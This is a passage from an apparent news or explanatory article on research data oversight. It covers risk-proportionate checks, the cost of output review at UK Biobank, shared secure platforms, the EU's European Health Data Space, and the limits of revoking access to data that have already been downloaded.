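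More oversight can also backfire if it makes systems slow and awkward. Inoue warns that researchers may then save data locally or send files to one another informally, creating the copies that the system was meant to prevent. The proposed answer is to match checks to risk. Routine analysis would go through quickly, while closer scrutiny might apply to linking records in ways that could identify people, sending data abroad or training a model.

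Inoue gives no figures for the cost of these measures but acknowledges that poorer institutions and countries may struggle to pay for them, and recommends shared infrastructure. As an indication of scale, UK Biobank estimated that checking outputs by hand, just one of the tasks, would take 80 staff. A small repository could not afford its own system, but it could store its data on a larger platform that already has one.

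Continuous oversight works best where the data have never left the platform. The EU is moving towards this with its European Health Data Space, still being set up, where researchers will need a permit to analyse health records in secure environments. Suspending an account does not remove a copy from a laptop or change a model already trained on it. The last UK Biobank projects with downloaded data may keep it until April 2027. For those copies, UK Biobank can ask for confirmation, inspect a few institutions and withhold future access from any that refuse.
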